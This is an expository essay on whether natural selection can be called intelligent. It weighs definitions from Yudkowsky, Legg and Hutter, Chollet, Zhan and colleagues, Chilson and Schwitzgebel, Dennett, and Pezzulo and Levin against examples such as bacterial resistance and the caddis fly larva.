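Yudkowsky answered Hanson by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to reach unlikely goals in many areas without using much time, energy or computation. By this definition, a general who wins with fewer troops is more intelligent than one who wins with more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adopted the idea as a working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), stating it as optimisation power divided by resources used.

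Natural selection does well on the "cross-domain" part, since it can act on anything that affects reproduction. But it has to run every experiment in the real world, so Yudkowsky put its intelligence at zero, as the limiting case of design without thought.

Zero is too low if random search is the baseline, because in the earlier example of a machine with 20 switches, the breeder gained 0.02 bits per test and the random searcher gained only 0.00002.

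The division also gives some absurd results. A single random setting of those switches scores about 1.2 bits on average, so someone who stops after one try gets 1.2 bits per test, 60 times the breeder's figure. This happens because each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough, so bits become harder to gain as a search goes on. When Hanson objected to the division, Yudkowsky conceded that it was handwaving. If one mind gains 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gains 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed.

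Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because the inputs and outputs of thinking have no common unit. Two copies of an essay, for instance, are worth little more than one. Market prices would supply a unit, but they depend on the intelligence of whoever set them. A reader suggested looking instead at whether a system can use extra resources. Selection does well by that standard, since a larger population supplies more mutations, whereas a person with ten times the memory might be overwhelmed.

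Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. He was confident that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology. Nobody can test that, but smaller comparisons are possible, such as the enzyme experiments that took 17 rounds without foresight and five with a little foresight. A partial ordering can leave two systems unranked if each does better on some problems.

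Some people would leave efficiency out of the definition. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that it can be part of the goal instead. If the goal is a working pump by Friday, a slow searcher fails, and no separate penalty is needed. The argument is sound, but it shifts the disagreement to which goal to choose. Selection meets the goal of producing an eye at some point in the history of life, but not the goal of producing one within a century. Fitness doesn't include a deadline either. An organism that wastes energy leaves fewer offspring, but a lineage that takes a million generations to improve is harmed by the delay only if a competitor overtakes it or conditions change first.

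### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, consider limits on resources either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they point out, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as

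Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events |
| μ | An environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
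| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Simple environments count for more because each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. A 3-bit description gives a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit description gives 1/1,024. If these were the only two environments, an agent that earned half the possible reward in the simple one and nothing in the complex one would score 64 times as much as an agent that earned the full reward in only the complex one. For the same reason, Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that tries out actions and usually repeats whichever has worked best in the same situation.

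According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the definition grew out of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward and has the highest possible Υ, but no computer could run it. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would score very highly. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning programs might do better across all of E.

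### Is selection an agent in this sense?

The formula doesn't require an agent to have a mind or a body. An agent can be any rule that turns a history into actions, and selection can supply one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of individuals that always guess 0, 1 and 2. Each leaves two offspring after a right guess and one after a wrong guess, and the offspring make the same guess as their parent. One head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. After 20 tosses, the individuals that guess 1 will typically make up 94% of the population. A randomly chosen member is then right about 49% of the time, compared with 33% at the start. If the coins were biased strongly enough towards heads, the population would come to guess 2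 instead.

Another of their examples is a playground slide. An agent can rest at the bottom for a small immediate reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Rewards shrink with time, so an agent earns 1/16 in total by always resting and 1/3 by climbing whenever it can. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs. Selection has the same weakness when a change is harmful until another accompanies it, like the wider cylinder in the village pump. It can get past such a step by luck, but it cannot favour a harmful change for the sake of a later gain.

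These examples work because one individual's success does not reduce another's. In the Hawk-Dove game, one individual's success can reduce another's, so the population's total reward falls while selection operates as usual. A gene pool in that situation is poorly described as an agent that tries to maximise reward. Life as a whole is not a single agent either, since each species has its own gene pool. It makes more sense to ask how intelligent an evolving population is at a particular task than how intelligent "evolution" is. With that restriction, Legg and Hutter's formula gives selection some intelligence whenever it does better than random actions would.

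### How efficiently does selection learn?

Chollet objects to definitions that reward skill, however the system came by it. A programmer can build skill into a machine in advance, or buy it with unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

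averaged over the ways the training could go. Generalisation difficulty is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how far the simplest solution to the training examples falls short of what new situations require. Priors are the share of the solution already built into the system. Experience is the relevant information the system receives that is new to it. Each task also has a weight for how much people value it, and the final score is the average over a chosen set of tasks.

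In Chollet's example, a fast learner takes in everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course, while a slow learner needs 90 more steps that repeat the same material. His formula counts all 100 steps as experience for the slow learner, because the information was still new to it each time. A gene pool is a very slow learner in this sense, because selection has to keep removing the same harmful mutations.

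Chollet counts the brain's inherited general strategies for turning experience into skill as part of intelligence, but treats inherited knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, as a prior that lowers the score. The closest equivalents to those strategies in evolution are recombination and the developmental biases that past selection has produced. In the simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues, such biases let an organism produce five useful bodies that it had never been selected for. This is a modest form of generalisation, so selection would score above zero, but far below a person who can learn a game in minutes.

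The size of the gap depends on the tasks. Chollet bases his test on tasks that matter to people, and selection could hardly begin most of them. Tasks that involved digesting new chemicals would suit bacteria much better. He recommends comparing two systems only on tasks that both can learn, at the same level of skill and with similar priors. A gene pool and a person rarely meet those conditions.

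He also doesn't claim that his definition is the one true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

### Counting failures

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, propose a simpler measure, the number of failed attempts before a success. They took the idea from natural selection, which they picture as a queue of individuals outside a room. Each goes in, answers a question, and vanishes if the answer is wrong. The species passes if anyone answers correctly before the queue runs out.

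Zhan and colleagues distinguish three levels of intelligence by how the number of failures before success varies across versions of a task. At the lowest level, Limited, both the average and the variance are infinite because very long runs of failure are too common. At the highest, Autonomous, both are finite. For example, if the chance of more than n failures is 1/n, the average is infinite, even though half of all problems take no more than two failures. If the chance is 1/n³, both the average and the variance are finite. The levels make sense only for tasks with no upper limit on difficulty, because even blind guessing has a finite average on a single problem with a fixed chance of success. If bacteria become resistant to a drug once in 100 million divisions, they will fail about 100 million times first, so a finite average in this case is little evidence of intelligence.

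In this scheme, natural selection tests solutions and the species produces them. The distinction is useful because death alone doesn't generate new solutions. But a species can produce them only through mutation, recombination and what earlier rounds of selection have left in its genes. People who ask whether natural selection is intelligent usually mean the whole cycle of variation and selection, and that cycle can be scored by counting its failures, like any other search. It would score badly compared with an engineer, although the measure counts the death of a bacterium and the death of an elephant as one failure each.

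### Is there a single scale?

The definitions so far assume that different abilities can be combined into one score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence is not a single quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments using information. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list or weight them. Two equally reasonable formulas could therefore give the same system very different scores.

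They are writing about AI, which they call "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern, but their argument applies at least as well to natural selection. Suppose selection scores 9 for inventing molecules and 1 for planning ahead, and people score 3 and 8. People win by 5.5 to 5 if the two abilities are weighted equally, but selection wins by 5.8 to 5 if inventing molecules gets 60% of the weight.

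Some comparisons hold despite such reversals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess computer is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard. Likewise, a person outperforms natural selection under any reasonable weighting of tasks that must be finished within a year. Judging which of the two is more intelligent overall, however, requires choosing tasks and weights, and the evidence can't determine that choice.

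### Must the maker of humans be intelligent?

A maker can lack an ability that its product has. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, were not superhuman chess players. Similarly, a wasteful process can build an efficient machine if it has enough time. Yudkowsky said that people confuse the maker with the product when they make the old argument that evolution must be efficient, or at least intelligent, because it built human beings.

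He added that people pursue human goals, which differ from fitness. Someone who uses contraception to have time for mathematics is optimising effectively, but not for anything that natural selection favoured. Proving a theorem therefore does not directly increase fitness, even though selection helped produce the brain that found the proof.

The reply defeats the argument, but it doesn't establish that selection is unintelligent. Chollet's distinction between a process and its output gives some support to the view that selection is intelligent. He says that if an engineer works out the answer to a puzzle and writes it into a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was in the engineer's thinking. A spider that hunts from birth is a little like that program. It did not work out how to hunt, so whatever intelligence went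 into its technique belongs mostly to the evolutionary process that produced it. People, however, go on to acquire skills that their genes never specified, so selection can get credit for their ability to learn without getting credit for everything they learn.

### Competence without comprehension

In 1868 a critic named MacKenzie complained that Darwin's theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of wisdom, because it meant that a beautiful machine could be made without anyone knowing how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), accepts this as an accurate summary and thinks Darwin was right. He compares Darwin's idea with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, and calls such ability "competence without comprehension".

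His main example is the larva of the caddis fly, which builds a sieve to catch food in running water. The sieve has much in common with a lobster trap, and there are good reasons for the features of both. The trap's makers understood and discussed the reasons for its design, which are set out in a patent application. Nobody ever thought of the reasons for the sieve. They are not represented in the larva's brain or anywhere in the process of selection, which kept the sieves that worked. Dennett calls reasons like these "free-floating rationales". According to a review in Public Discourse, he also holds that natural selection is not an agent with purposes.

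Comprehension does not completely separate people from natural selection. Dennett allows that some features of lobster traps may have come from blind trial and error over centuries, and the students in Lille improved their wheels with theories that were mostly incomplete or wrong. Dennett also thinks that comprehension comes in degrees and is built from parts that have none, such as the proteins in a nerve cell. The mindlessness of mutations and deaths is therefore not enough to rule out comprehension in evolution. A stronger reason to rule it out is that no part of the process compares possible designs before they exist, or uses the reason for one design to work out another. A trap maker who knows why the entrance narrows can apply the idea to a crab pot the next day.

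Other researchers are more willing to attribute intelligence to systems that comprehend nothing. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) starts from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James, a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. By a goal, Pezzulo and Levin mean only a state that the system tends to reach, whether or not it knows anything about that state. They apply the definition to cells and tissues as well as animals. For example, a kidney tubule in a newt is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. When experimenters make the cells much larger, fewer of them form the ring, and if they are large enough, a single cell bends round on itself to make the same tube. Tadpoles with eyes on their tails can learn to use them, although the eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain.

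Their examples are products of evolution, and calling a tissue intelligent is different from calling selection intelligent. They do write that evolution "discovered" a recipe for intelligence, but discoveries can happen by chance. Watson and Szathmáry come closer to a claim about the process itself when they argue that evolution learns from past environments. Chis-Ciure and Levin define biological intelligence as efficiency compared with random search, and selection would usually get a positive score on their measure. Dennett could accept all of this, because efficiency and learning are kinds of competence. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call competence alone "intelligent".

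James's definition does reveal a substantive difference. The newt's tissue reaches the same tube by another route when its cells change. Selection also finds different routes to similar results, as when eyes evolved independently in several lineages. But if conditions change, selection stops favouring the old result, and cave fish lose their eyes. Its only constant "goal" is that variants with more offspring become more common, which is compatible with almost any outcome, including extinction. Fixed goals are therefore easier to find in particular traits, while conditions stay the same, than in selection as a whole.

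### Does it have a mind?

Yudkowsky contrasts his tiger, which follows its prey, with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people deflect the asteroid, it does not correct its path, and no replacement comes from the asteroid belt. An evolving population is more like the tiger. When doctors switch to a second antibiotic, bacteria often evolve resistance to that one too.

This makes it useful to talk about what bacteria are "trying" to do, but usefulness is weak evidence of a mind. Dennett calls predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires the intentional stance. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests taking this stance only when it predicts more information than it takes to state, and when there is no better description. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is better than "it wants to land heads". With bacteria, a biologist may be able to predict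 resistance without being able to predict which mutation will cause it, so the language of goals saves effort. But the test depends on what the observer knows. Someone who could track every cell wouldn't need the stance, and Yudkowsky notes that a powerful enough mind might not need it for people either.

A better test for a mind is whether the system has representations, meaning internal states that stand for things and that it can use when those things are absent. Natural selection can produce brains that have such representations, but it has none itself. A genome carries information about past environments, such as the length of the winters, but a gene pool contains only variants that have occurred, so it can't represent a design that no organism has had.

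Most of these definitions deliberately leave open whether a system has experiences. Legg and Hutter care about understanding and consciousness only as far as they affect performance. They would count even the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which answers every question from a gigantic table, as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. MIRI also defines intelligence by results and keeps "consciousness" as a separate word. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that intelligence and consciousness may not occur together in unfamiliar systems, so a high degree of intelligence would not by itself show that something can feel.

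Scoring high on any of these measures would therefore not be evidence that natural selection feels anything. The evidence that people have experiences includes what they report and how closely those reports match events in their brains. Selection makes no reports and has no known counterpart to a brain, and births, deaths and inheritance explain its results without one.
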